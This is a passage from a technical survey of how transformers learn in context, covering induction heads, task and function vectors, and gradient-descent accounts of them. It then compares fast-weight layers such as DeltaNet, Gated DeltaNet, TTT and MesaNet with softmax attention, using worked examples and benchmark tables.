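Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in small transformers without MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate them with the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where the name "Dursleys" keeps returning. The model reads it as several tokens, the last two being "urs" and "leys". Two heads in different layers work together:

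1. A head in an earlier layer gives each position information about the token before it. The position of "leys" now also records that "urs" came before.
2. When "urs" appears again, the query of the induction head matches keys that record "urs" as the previous token. Its attention therefore goes to the earlier "leys".
3. The induction head copies "leys" to the current position, which raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

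The first step requires its own layer, so an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form induction heads. The layer that performs this step has much the same function as the copying layer in the regression models.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this advantage jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, which means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, except in one-layer models, which showed neither change.

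Two interventions suggest that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token, which makes the first step of the circuit unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models learned in context, and deeper models started to do so earlier. The researchers also switched off single heads in small models. In those without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run this test on their large models, where the evidence is mostly that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. Another mechanism that forms at that time could be responsible for the improvement.

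In large models, some induction heads match by meaning. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one that helps to translate sentences. Another worked on lines such as "March snake: 0", "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. The numbering is arbitrary, so the model must get it from the prompt. The head finds similar lines and copies their numbers, which is closer to a nearest-neighbour method than to fitting a model by repeated correction.

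### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model condenses its examples into a single vector. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow". To separate the task from the question, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on the examples followed by an unrelated word, such as "Plum →".
2. Save the hidden vector of the last arrow at an intermediate layer. This is the task vector.
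3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, without examples.
4. At the same layer, replace the arrow's vector with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.

The experiments covered 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Across the models, replacing the examples with the task vector kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of an ordinary few-shot prompt. With neither examples nor vector, the models reached only 10 to 20% accuracy. Results differed widely between tasks. LLaMA 13B named capital cities correctly in 84% of cases with the vector and 86% with the examples, but gave the correct previous letter of the alphabet in only 34% of cases with the vector and 50% with the examples. Pythia 2.8B's accuracy in translating from English to Spanish fell from 76% with the examples to 26% with the vector.

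Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the examples and the vector conflict. They gave the model examples of one task, such as turning verbs into the past tense, and inserted the vector for another, turning them into the "-ing" form. The model gave the "-ing" form in 95% of cases, so the vector largely overrode the examples.

Some task vectors can be decoded into words that describe the task. When Hendel and colleagues converted LLaMA 13B's French-to-English vector into vocabulary scores, "English" and "translate" were among the 20 highest-scoring tokens, although neither word was in the prompt. The same conversion in Pythia 12B gave mostly function words and single letters.

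This two-part structure is compatible with gradient descent, because a model that fits weights to its examples also turns the examples into parameters and then applies those parameters to the new input. However, the vector for LLaMA 13B has only 5,120 entries, far too few to contain a French dictionary, so it can at most determine how the model uses the vocabulary stored in its slow weights.

### Function vectors

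Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task shown in the examples. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many few-shot prompts for one task. They then ran the model on prompts in which the examples' answers were shuffled, so that "hot" might be paired with the opposite of another word. In these runs, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

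A few heads had most of the effect. Todd and colleagues used the top 10 of 448 in GPT-J and the top 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs. Adding it to the hidden vector of the last token, about a third of the way through the network, produced these average accuracies on six tasks, in percent:

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with function vector | No examples | No examples, with function vector |
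|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The test includes only questions that the model answers correctly after ten intact examples, so 100% would mean full recovery. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave an antonym of x in 0.3% of cases without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

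Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, although it should have worked there too if it contained the answer or simply shifted the output towards likely answers. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers computations in the layers that follow. For tasks such as antonyms and capitals, this account competes with the gradient descent explanation, since the examples would be selecting a function already stored in the slow weights during pretraining.

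### Where a single vector fails

In October 2026, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, repeated both tests on newer models. With eight examples, Qwen3-8B had the following accuracies, in percent:

| Task | No examples | Few-shot prompt | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0 | 68.8 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 |
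| Upper case | 0 | 100 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100 |
| Reversing a list | 0 | 67.2 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 |
| Removing duplicates | 0 | 76.6 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 |

Single vectors worked well for changing letters to upper case and poorly for reversing lists. On Llama 3.1 8B, neither type of vector reached more than 7% accuracy on either list task.

The task operator is Xiong and colleagues' own method. For each head, it records how much attention the examples take away from the other tokens and which blend of values they contribute, averaged over several inputs. It then applies both changes when the model runs without examples. Unlike the two vectors, it acts throughout the input and the answer. When they restricted it to the fixed parts of the prompt in Qwen3-4B, accuracy on reversal fell from 39.1% to 7.8%, while accuracy on translation did not change. So for reversal, the examples affect how the model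 processes each element of the list, not just a single summary at the end.

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) draw on gradient descent to explain task vectors. They analysed linear transformers whose prompts contain an input, an arrow and a target as separate tokens. At certain critical points of the training loss, the arrow tokens form weighted sums of all the examples. They conjecture that a task vector likewise acts as a single example that combines those in the prompt.

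A gradient step from zero on a single example gives the matrix $y x^\top$, up to a factor, whose outputs are all multiples of $y$. Suppose the task is to swap $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Adding the two examples gives the blended input $(1, 1)$ with the target $(1, 1)$, and the resulting matrix sends both original inputs to $(1, 1)$. A step on the two separate examples gives $y_1 x_1^\top + y_2 x_2^\top$, which swaps them correctly. Dong and colleagues designed tasks that no single blended example can solve in this linear setting, and task vectors failed on them in real language models too. The failures support the idea of a blended example, but they are weaker evidence that the rest of the model then takes a gradient step on it, because a single vector could also fail on a complicated task by holding too little information.

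*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that task vectors in small models trained on synthetic tasks are often weak and mixed with information about the particular question.

### Which heads matter for few-shot prompts

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt ranked all the heads in each model twice, first by how well they continue repeated random tokens and then by the effect that Todd and colleagues had measured. The top 2% of heads in the two rankings overlapped little, and in seven models not at all. But heads that scored high on one measure usually scored fairly high on the other.

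This correlation affects the results of experiments that switch heads off. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. But when Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads and kept any that were also top function-vector heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

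The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them by their effect on few-shot prompts but selected induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens. They used different tasks for selection and testing, which removes the most obvious circularity. Their result does not contradict the measurements of Olsson and colleagues. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap between the two kinds of head narrowed with size. The term "in-context learning" has covered both predicting a long text better and solving a few-shot task, which are different abilities.

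In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

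A few-shot prompt for sentiment classification shows that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", and which texts get which label. Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the distinction between task recognition, which uses only the set of possible answers, and task learning, which uses the pairing of texts with labels. If a model mostly recognises tasks, wrong labels in the prompt should reduce its accuracy only slightly.

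*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), by Min and colleagues, found that replacing the labels in the examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped because they showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. Even random English words worked better as labels than no labels.

The finding does not extend to tasks with open-ended answers. When Todd and colleagues shuffled the examples, GPT-J missed about 60% of the questions it had answered correctly with intact examples, and Llama 2 70B missed nearly half. Counting only those questions exaggerates the drop, because some of the original correct answers were lucky. Shuffled examples still worked far better than none.

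Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, traced task recognition and task learning to different attention heads, mainly in Llama 3 8B. They scored each head for recognition by how strongly its output points towards the labels in general, and for learning by how well its output separates the right label from the wrong ones. On average across seven classification datasets, switching off the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were labels, right or wrong, from nearly 100% to about 20%. Switching off the top learning heads cut this share by only about 10%, but cut accuracy by about 30%.

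The heads were selected using scores that favor effects much like these, so changing the prompts is a better test. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example texts, leaving no mapping to learn, the learning heads hardly mattered, while the recognition heads remained essential. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1, the learning heads mattered as much as they had with the original prompts. The model therefore takes some of the mapping from the prompt.

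Induction heads overlapped mainly with the recognition heads. The learning heads attended mostly to the new input and much less to the labels in the examples. A head that takes a gradient step at the last position would have to attend to the examples from that position, so the learning heads do not resemble the regression construction. They could still use information that earlier layers had moved from the examples into the new input.

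### What gradient descent on the labels would predict

Random labels may seem to refute the idea that the model reduces an error on them, but a small calculation shows otherwise. Suppose a classifier starts with a probability of 2% for "positive", 2% for "negative" and 96% for everything else, which we treat as one option. Half the examples belong to each class. The dot product between the new input and an example is 1.5 if they belong to the same class and 0.5 if they do not. One gradient step changes the score of option $c$ by

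$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_{i,c} - p_c)\,(x_i^\top x_*)$$

where $y_{i,c}$ is 1 if example $i$ has the label $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_c$ is the starting probability. With a learning rate of 10, the average changes are:

| Labels in the examples | Right label | Wrong label | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | +7.3 | +2.3 | −9.6 |
| random | +4.8 | +4.8 | −9.6 |
| flipped | +2.3 | +7.3 | −9.6 |

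With random labels, the classifier still learns to answer with one of the two labels. The examples favor neither label, so any preference from earlier training determines the answer. A model that can already judge sentiment would lose little accuracy, as Min and colleagues observed. Gradient descent therefore predicts task recognition, as does selection among known tasks.

Flipped labels, where every "positive" becomes "negative" and vice versa, are more informative. In the calculation, they favour the wrong label by 5, and the answer reverses if this outweighs the earlier preference. A model that could only recognise the sentiment task would keep giving the usual answers. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) found that large models can follow flipped labels that contradict what they learned in pretraining, while small models tend to ignore them.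 So large models use the pairing of texts and labels, as gradient descent would. But they might also recognise the task as "give the opposite answer", since the antonym vectors show that language models have a stored function for opposites.

### Copying as a single gradient step

Defenders of the gradient-descent account can reply that copying is itself a gradient step. Dong and colleagues point out that a head that returns earlier answers, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the current one, gives the same prediction as a linear model on features of the inputs after one gradient step from zero. The head that matched months and animals roughly fits this description, as does an induction head. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) go further in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, proving that adapting parameters and routing information through context are both equivalent to kernel ridge regression.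 Their proof assumes a squared loss, linear prediction heads and fixed features. The last assumption is doubtful for language models, because the features in their later layers depend on the examples.

The reply is correct, but it leaves the claim nearly uninformative, as it did for a single regression layer that starts from zero. The gradient-descent description becomes informative only if the model then corrects the first step's errors.

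Suppose the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ both have the target 5, so the first feature alone explains both examples. One gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1 gives the weights $(5, 2.5)$. The second feature gets a positive weight only because it was present in one of the examples. Further steps move the weights toward $(5, 0)$. For the new input $(0, 1)$, copying, which corresponds to the single step, therefore predicts 2.5, while repeated correction ends at 0. Tests with overlapping features like these could distinguish the two in language models.

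Zhou and colleagues found that surprising examples have a larger influence. This hints at some form of correction, because a head that only copies would add the same amount however surprising the example was. The most direct evidence for gradient descent would be a head whose values contain the model's errors on the examples, but none of the experiments on induction heads, function vectors or learning heads isolated one.

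## Layers designed to learn from the context, 2021–2026

Researchers have to infer whether an ordinary language model performs gradient descent on its prompt from its weights, hidden vectors and answers. Another line of work builds the update into the architecture, so that it doesn't have to be inferred. The designers choose an inner loss, a rule that reduces it as the model reads, and a memory that holds the result. Ordinary training on text then sets the slow weights around this memory. This work started with DeltaNet, the linear transformer with the delta rule that Schlag and colleagues introduced in 2021. In DeltaNet, each token moves a matrix $W_t$ one gradient step towards returning the value $v_t$ for the key $k_t$.

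### Feedback in the slow or the fast network

In DeltaNet, both the slow and the fast network are single layers without feedback. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers*, added feedback to each of them in turn. Their Delta RNN has a second fast matrix $R_t$, which acts on the layer's own previous output:

$$o_t = W_t q_t + R_t\, f(o_{t-1})$$

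The function $f$ is a softmax, which keeps the updates stable. The slow network writes both matrices with the delta rule, so the inner loss is still a squared error. The memory consists of the two matrices and the last output. The Delta LSTM has six fast matrices. In the Recurrent Delta Net, the fast network is still a single matrix, but the slow network also uses the last output to compute the next key, value, query and write strength.

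On WikiText-103 with 256 tokens of context, the transformer had a perplexity of 34.1, DeltaNet 35.2, the Delta RNN 35.0 and the Delta LSTM 33.8. The Delta LSTM's result was the best of the four, but it had about 7% more parameters than the transformer. A fast network with several layers but no feedback did worse than DeltaNet, at 36.8, so complexity alone did not help. When the Delta RNN carried its memory through the whole text, its perplexity fell to 32.8.

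A model with feedback needs the output for one token before it can process the next, so it cannot process a training text in parallel. As Irie and Gershman note, this makes training inefficient, and most later designs omit feedback.

### Training the delta rule in parallel

DeltaNet had a milder form of the same problem, because each update depends on what the memory returned after the previous one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, found a way around it. Every update adds an outer product with the current key, so the memory is always a sum:

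$$W_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} u_i k_i^\top, \qquad u_t = \beta_t\Big(v_t - \sum_{i<t} u_i\,(k_i^\top k_t)\Big)$$

The bracket is the error that the memory makes on the new pair. For the values 5, 2, 3 and 5 in the earlier example, the delta rule with $\beta = 1$ gives $u = 5, 2, -2$ and $1.6$. DeltaNet is therefore linear attention that writes corrections instead of values. Nobody has isolated a head of this kind in an ordinary language model.

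The formula also means the whole matrix doesn't have to be computed after every token. Yang and colleagues split the text into chunks and compute all the corrections in a chunk mainly by multiplying matrices, which graphics processors do very quickly. They pass only $W$ to the next chunk, and the result is the same as processing one token at a time.

The method made it possible to train a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, far more than Schlag and colleagues had used, on 100 billion tokens. A separate change, dividing each key by its length instead of by the sum of its entries, lowered perplexity from 31.1 to 28.0 in a model with 340 million parameters.

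### Combining decay with the delta rule

The delta rule corrects one association at a time, so it cannot quickly clear the memory when the text changes subject. Mamba2, a recurrent model by Dao and Gu, can clear it quickly by multiplying the whole memory matrix by a factor $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1 before each write. But it adds the new value regardless of what the memory already holds. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) combined the two rules.

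The combination follows from two gradient steps. The first reduces a penalty on large weights, $\frac{1-\lambda_t}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$, whose gradient is $(1-\lambda_t)W$. With a learning rate of 1, it gives

$$W' = W_{t-1} - (1-\lambda_t)\,W_{t-1} = \lambda_t W_{t-1}$$

The second is a delta step that starts from the shrunken matrix:

$$W_t = W' + \beta_t\,(v_t - W' k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

In ordinary training, the first step is called weight decay. The slow weights compute $\lambda_t$ from the current token, as they do $\beta_t$, so the model can learn when to forget.

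Suppose the memory is $W = (5, 2)$ and the model writes 3 at the key $(1, 0)$ with $\beta = 1$. The delta rule alone gives $(3, 2)$. Halving the memory and then adding the new value gives $(5.5, 1)$, so reading at the key returns 5.5 instead of 3. Halving the memory and then applying the delta rule gives $(3, 1)$, which stores the new value exactly and halves the unrelated one. If the decay factor $\lambda$ is 0 instead of one half, the result is $(3, 0)$, which contains only the new pair.

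Yang and colleagues tested the three rules on needle-in-a-haystack tasks, in which the model has to return one item hidden in a long text. The models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the texts were about 4,000 tokens long. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Hidden item and surrounding text | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass-key in repetitive filler | 99.0 | 65.4 | 91.4 |
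| number in real essays | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| long random identifier in real essays | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

When the filler is repetitive, the model has little to store, so decay only does harm. Essays fill the memory with material that the question does not need, and DeltaNet cannot remove it quickly. In the third task, the model must store a much more complicated value, and Mamba2's accuracy drops most. Even Gated DeltaNet fails in almost three quarters of these cases.

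### A small network as the memory

A matrix can represent only linear relations between keys and values. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, therefore allowed the memory to be any small model $f$ with weights $W$. Each token becomes a training example for this inner model:

$$L_t(W) = \lVert f(k_t; W) - v_t \rVert^2, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla L_t, \qquad o_t = f(q_t; W_t)$$

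The result is called a test-time-training (TTT) layer because the inner model keeps training when the network is in use. The inner model $f$ is a linear map in TTT-Linear and a two-layer network in TTT-MLP, with a hidden layer four times as wide as its input. Both also include a residual connection and rescale the output. The slow weights supply the keys, values and queries, the inner learning rate and the starting point $W_0$. An outer training procedure must differentiate through the inner gradient steps to train these slow weights.

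For speed, the layer processes tokens in groups of 16 and computes all the gradients in a group at the weights reached after the previous group. If a single group covered the whole text, every gradient would be computed at $W_0$. Sun and colleagues prove that this case is exactly linear attention when $f$ is linear, $W_0 = 0$, and the learning rate is suitable, because the layer then predicts zero for every token and each error equals the value. Smaller groups let the gradients take more of the layer's earlier writes into account.

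They used this link to build TTT-Linear out of linear attention, one change at a time, in models with 125 million parameters:

| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| linear attention | 15.23 |
| learned starting point $W_0$ | 15.27 |
| rescaling and residual connection in $f$ | 14.05 |
| groups of 16 tokens instead of 2,048 | 12.35 |
| learned inner learning rate | 11.99 |
| surrounding architecture taken from Mamba | 11.09 |

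The largest gain came from using smaller groups, which lets later updates correct earlier ones. This is good evidence that error correction itself makes such a layer better at predicting text.

Titans, a design by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, also uses a small network as its memory and adds two standard training techniques to the inner loop. One is the weight decay of Gated DeltaNet. The other is momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next:

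$$U_t = \mu_t U_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla L_t(W_{t-1}), \qquad W_t = \lambda_t W_{t-1} + U_t$$

A token that produces a large error therefore goes on changing the memory for several tokens afterwards.

### Solving the regression at every token

All these rules take a step on the latest token or group and then move on. The mesa-layer instead finds the matrix that fits all the pairs read so far. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, made this idea practical for language models. The inner loss is a sum over the whole context:

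$$L_t(W) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t} c_{t,i}\,\lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(W \Lambda W^\top)$$

The weight $c_{t,i}$ combines the write strength of token $i$ with all the decay since then, and the last term is a penalty on large weights, with strengths in the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$. Finding the minimum does not require the old tokens, because the loss depends on them only through two running sums:

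$$G_t = \lambda_t G_{t-1} + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad H_t = \lambda_t H_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = G_t\,(H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t$$

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues proposed this least-squares formula in 2023 as a description of deep transformers. Here it includes decay and is built into a single layer. The inverse still corrects for overlapping keys.

An example with two key-value pairs shows the difference from a gradient step. The key $(1, 0)$ has the value 4, and the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ has the value 2. All methods start from $W = 0$ and use a learning rate or write strength of 1, with no decay or penalty.

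| Method | $W$ | Returned for the first key | Returned for the second key |
|---|---|---|---|
| one gradient step on both pairs | $(2.8, 0.6)$ | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| one delta step per pair | $(3.04, -0.72)$ | 3.04 | 2 |
| least squares | $(4, -2)$ | 4 | 2 |

The delta rule gets the last pair right but introduces an error in the first. The mesa-layer has $G = (5.6, 1.2)$, which on its own would return 5.6 for the first key. The inverse of $H$ turns the query $(1, 0)$ into about $(1, -1.33)$, and multiplying this by $G$ gives $5.6 - 1.6 = 4$.

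The original mesa-layer updated the inverse after every token. According to von Oswald and colleagues, at around 400 million parameters it trained ten times more slowly than MesaNet and had about 23% higher perplexity, because it could not be trained with decay. For each query, MesaNet runs the conjugate gradient method instead of computing the inverse. This iterative solver only has to multiply $H$ by vectors. These products have the form of linear attention, so existing fast code can compute them.

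The main models used 30 iterations per query, but many queries need fewer. In most layers, one or two heads have a regression problem that gets harder to solve as the text grows, while the other heads' problems stay easy. When von Oswald and colleagues stopped each head's iterations once it reached a fixed accuracy, the model averaged about nine iterations per query and predicted text equally well.

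The following table compares the designs. All of them except linear attention and Mamba2 have a squared error as their inner loss.

| Layer | Inner loss | Update | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $-v_t^\top W k_t$ | $W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ | one matrix |
| Mamba2 | $-v_t^\top W k_t + \frac{1-\lambda_t}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ | $W_t = \lambda_t W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ | one matrix |
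| DeltaNet | $\frac{1}{2}\lVert W k_t - v_t\rVert^2$ | $W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)k_t^\top$ | one matrix |
| Delta RNN | as DeltaNet, for each matrix | delta rule for $W_t$ and $R_t$ | two matrices, last output |
| Gated DeltaNet | as DeltaNet, after a step on the weight penalty | $W_t = \lambda_t W_{t-1} + \beta_t(v_t - \lambda_t W_{t-1}k_t)k_t^\top$ | one matrix |
| TTT layer | $\lVert f(k_t; W) - v_t\rVert^2$ | $W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta_t\nabla L_t$, in groups of 16 | weights of a small model |
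| Titans | as TTT layer | gradient step with momentum and decay | weights of a small model, momentum |
| Mesa-layer | squared error on all pairs so far, plus penalty | exact minimum, found by an iterative solver | two matrices |

### Comparisons with softmax attention

Three of the studies trained a softmax transformer with the same number of parameters on the same data. In the table below, lower perplexity is better, and the other rows give accuracy in percent. SWDE and FDA test the extraction of facts from web pages and PDF documents, and SQuAD tests question answering about a passage. The two averages cover six tests of this kind. The hybrids include some softmax attention layers.

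| Model and test | Transformer | Fast-weight model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, 1.3B: perplexity on Wikipedia | 16.85 | 16.87 | 16.55 |
| DeltaNet: SWDE | 66.6 | 49.5 | 71.0 |
| DeltaNet: FDA | 27.4 | 17.2 | 29.8 |
| DeltaNet: SQuAD | 31.5 | 37.4 | 43.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 1.3B: perplexity on Wikipedia | 18.53 | 16.42 | 15.91 |
| Gated DeltaNet: average recall | 37.0 | 30.6 | 40.1 |
| MesaNet, 1B: perplexity on government reports | 9.69 | 9.80 | – |
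| MesaNet: average recall | 52.3 | 41.8 | – |

The fast-weight models predict text about as well as transformers but are clearly worse at finding a particular fact in the context, except on SQuAD in the DeltaNet study. Gated DeltaNet's large perplexity advantage deserves some caution, because its developers trained every model with the same learning rate. Von Oswald and colleagues consider such comparisons unfair, including those in the Titans paper. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each model, average perplexity was about equal.

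Models with equal numbers of parameters can have different amounts of memory. If keys and values have 128 entries, the two matrices of a mesa head hold 32,768 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 128 tokens. MesaNet's training texts had 2,048 tokens, so by the end of a text a softmax head stores 16 times as much. Memory size also affects recall among fast-weight models. At 1.3 billion parameters, DeltaNet did slightly worse on SWDE than a model with twice as much memory, which had decay but no delta rule.

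Average perplexity hides this weakness because many tokens can be predicted from the few before them. Von Oswald and colleagues found that most recurrent models predicted the first 64 tokens of a text better than the transformer did, but later tokens less well. MesaNet kept its advantage past the 512th token. Many standard tests of common sense are also poor measures of memory. On one group of these tests, a transformer that could attend to only four tokens at a time scored 49.6%, compared with 51.6% for the full transformer.

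Results on few-shot prompts were mixed. With 100 examples, the 1-billion-parameter MesaNet solved 10.1% of word-scrambling problems, compared with 7.0% for the transformer and 7.9% for DeltaNet. The transformer did better on translation with 50 examples. This may be because unscrambling depends on a rule that the examples demonstrate, while translation also requires vocabulary from training, but both sets of scores are too low to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

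The type of memory matters more in very long texts. Sun and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on books, with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. The first version of Mamba stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, whereas both TTT models kept improving, as the transformer did. With the same training compute, TTT-MLP was worse than TTT-Linear in short contexts and better in long ones, which fits the idea that a larger memory helps only when there is enough to store.

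The savings in computation are also smaller in practice than in theory. Recurrent layers need a constant amount of work per token, but Sun and colleagues find that this helps only beyond about 8,000 tokens. TTT-MLP is slow because it must move many weights in and out of the processor's memory. A mesa-layer with 30 iterations needs roughly 30 times the arithmetic of linear attention, but it still generates text at a competitive speed because moving data takes more time than arithmetic during generation.

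### Why models mix both kinds of layer

Softmax attention retrieves single items precisely, while fast weights keep a running summary using fixed memory and compute per token. Irie and Gershman compare combining the two to the theory of complementary learning systems in neuroscience, in which two memory systems divide up tasks that neither could perform alone.

The DeltaNet hybrid in the table has full softmax attention in only two layers, but these raised its score on SWDE from 49.5% to 71.0%, above that of the pure transformer. In a 24-layer model, this design would reduce the store of keys and values to a twelfth of its size in a pure transformer. Another hybrid alternated DeltaNet layers with sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens. It reached a similar perplexity but scored only 53.3% on SWDE, as expected if the answer often lies outside the window.

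The Gated DeltaNet hybrids also use sliding windows, but their average recall exceeded the transformer's. This is at least partly because the test inputs had at most about 2,000 tokens and the window was about that long, so the attention layers could reach the whole input. The scores therefore do not show that these hybrids can find facts farther back than the window reaches. Sliding windows also help with comparing a token with its immediate neighbours, which linear attention does badly.

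Yang and colleagues describe interleaving the two kinds of layer as common practice and name MiniMax-01, a language model from 2025, as an example.

### Whether the inner optimisation matters

A good result from a layer with an inner loss does not prove that reducing the loss is what makes the layer good. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, tested this on two TTT designs, LaCT and ViTTT, both of which have small networks as memories. They obtained several results that are hard to reconcile with the idea of a memory that stores values under keys:

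- Taking more inner gradient steps when the trained model was in use reduced the inner loss but made its predictions worse.
- A LaCT language model trained from the start with gradient ascent, which increases the inner loss, had a perplexity of 16.19, compared with 16.43 for the original.
- Replacing the queries with the keys gave 16.18, so the model did not seem to need a separate address for reading.

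They also proved that if the last layer of the inner network is linear and has no constant term, the output always has the form of linear attention:

$$o_t = \Big(W_0 + \sum_{i \le t} g_i\,\phi_i(k_i)^\top\Big)\,\phi_{t+1}(q_t)$$

Here $W_0$ is the starting point of the last layer, $\phi_i$ is the earlier layers of the inner network at step $i$, and $g_i$ is the error signal at its output. In a step-by-step simplification of LaCT, the best version updated only the last layer and had a perplexity of 15.93. Plain linear attention, the final and simplest version, had a perplexity of 16.80. This was 0.37 points higher than the original design and 0.87 higher than the best version, but linear attention ran about 20 times as fast as the original.

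The inner loss used by LaCT and ViTTT helps explain the gradient-ascent result. This loss is $-v^\top f(k)$ rather than the squared error, so its error signal is $v$ regardless of what the memory already contains. Ascent only reverses the sign of the values, and the slow weights can undo that reversal during training, as Liu and colleagues point out.

With a squared error, the slow weights could not undo the change so easily. Suppose a memory returns 5 for a key of length one, and the target is 3. A delta step with $\beta = 1$ changes the answer to 3, but repeated steps in the opposite direction change it to 7, then 11, then 19. Changing the sign of the target would not stop this growth. The experiment therefore counts against describing LaCT as a memory that corrects its errors, but it provides little evidence about DeltaNet or MesaNet.

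The theorem also does not separate linear attention from gradient descent. The dual form of Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber had already shown that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as linear attention over its error signals. DeltaNet is distinct because its error signals depend on what the memory already holds. In the ablation by Sun and colleagues, going from one large group to groups of 16 tokens lowered perplexity by 1.7 points, which suggests that this dependence is valuable.

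Optimising further helps only modestly. MesaNet minimises its inner loss almost completely, but its average recall of 41.8% is only slightly above DeltaNet's 40.5% in the same study. Liu and colleagues saw worse predictions with extra steps, but this is not a fair test because they had trained the slow weights to work with fewer steps. MesaNet got worse in the opposite case, when it ran far fewer iterations than in training.

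Some useful updates do not reduce the inner loss. Irie and Gershman report that DeltaNet can track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones if $\beta$ can approach 2 instead of 1. Suppose the memory returns 1 for some key of length one, and the model writes the value 0 there with $\beta = 2$. The memory then returns $1 + 2 \times (0 - 1) = -1$, and another such write gives 1 again. The sign flips with every write, so it records whether the number of writes is odd or even, while the squared error stays the same. Viewed as gradient descent, the learning rate is so high that each step overshoots and makes no progress, but the update still computes odd or even correctly. A memory that only decays cannot do this, because multiplying by a positive factor never changes a sign.

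### From designed layers to ordinary transformers

Designed layers show, as the regression experiments did not, that a memory that corrects itself by gradient descent is useful for predicting ordinary text, and that training on text can find slow weights that supply it with suitable keys, values and learning rates. An ordinary transformer might therefore also benefit from developing such a memory.

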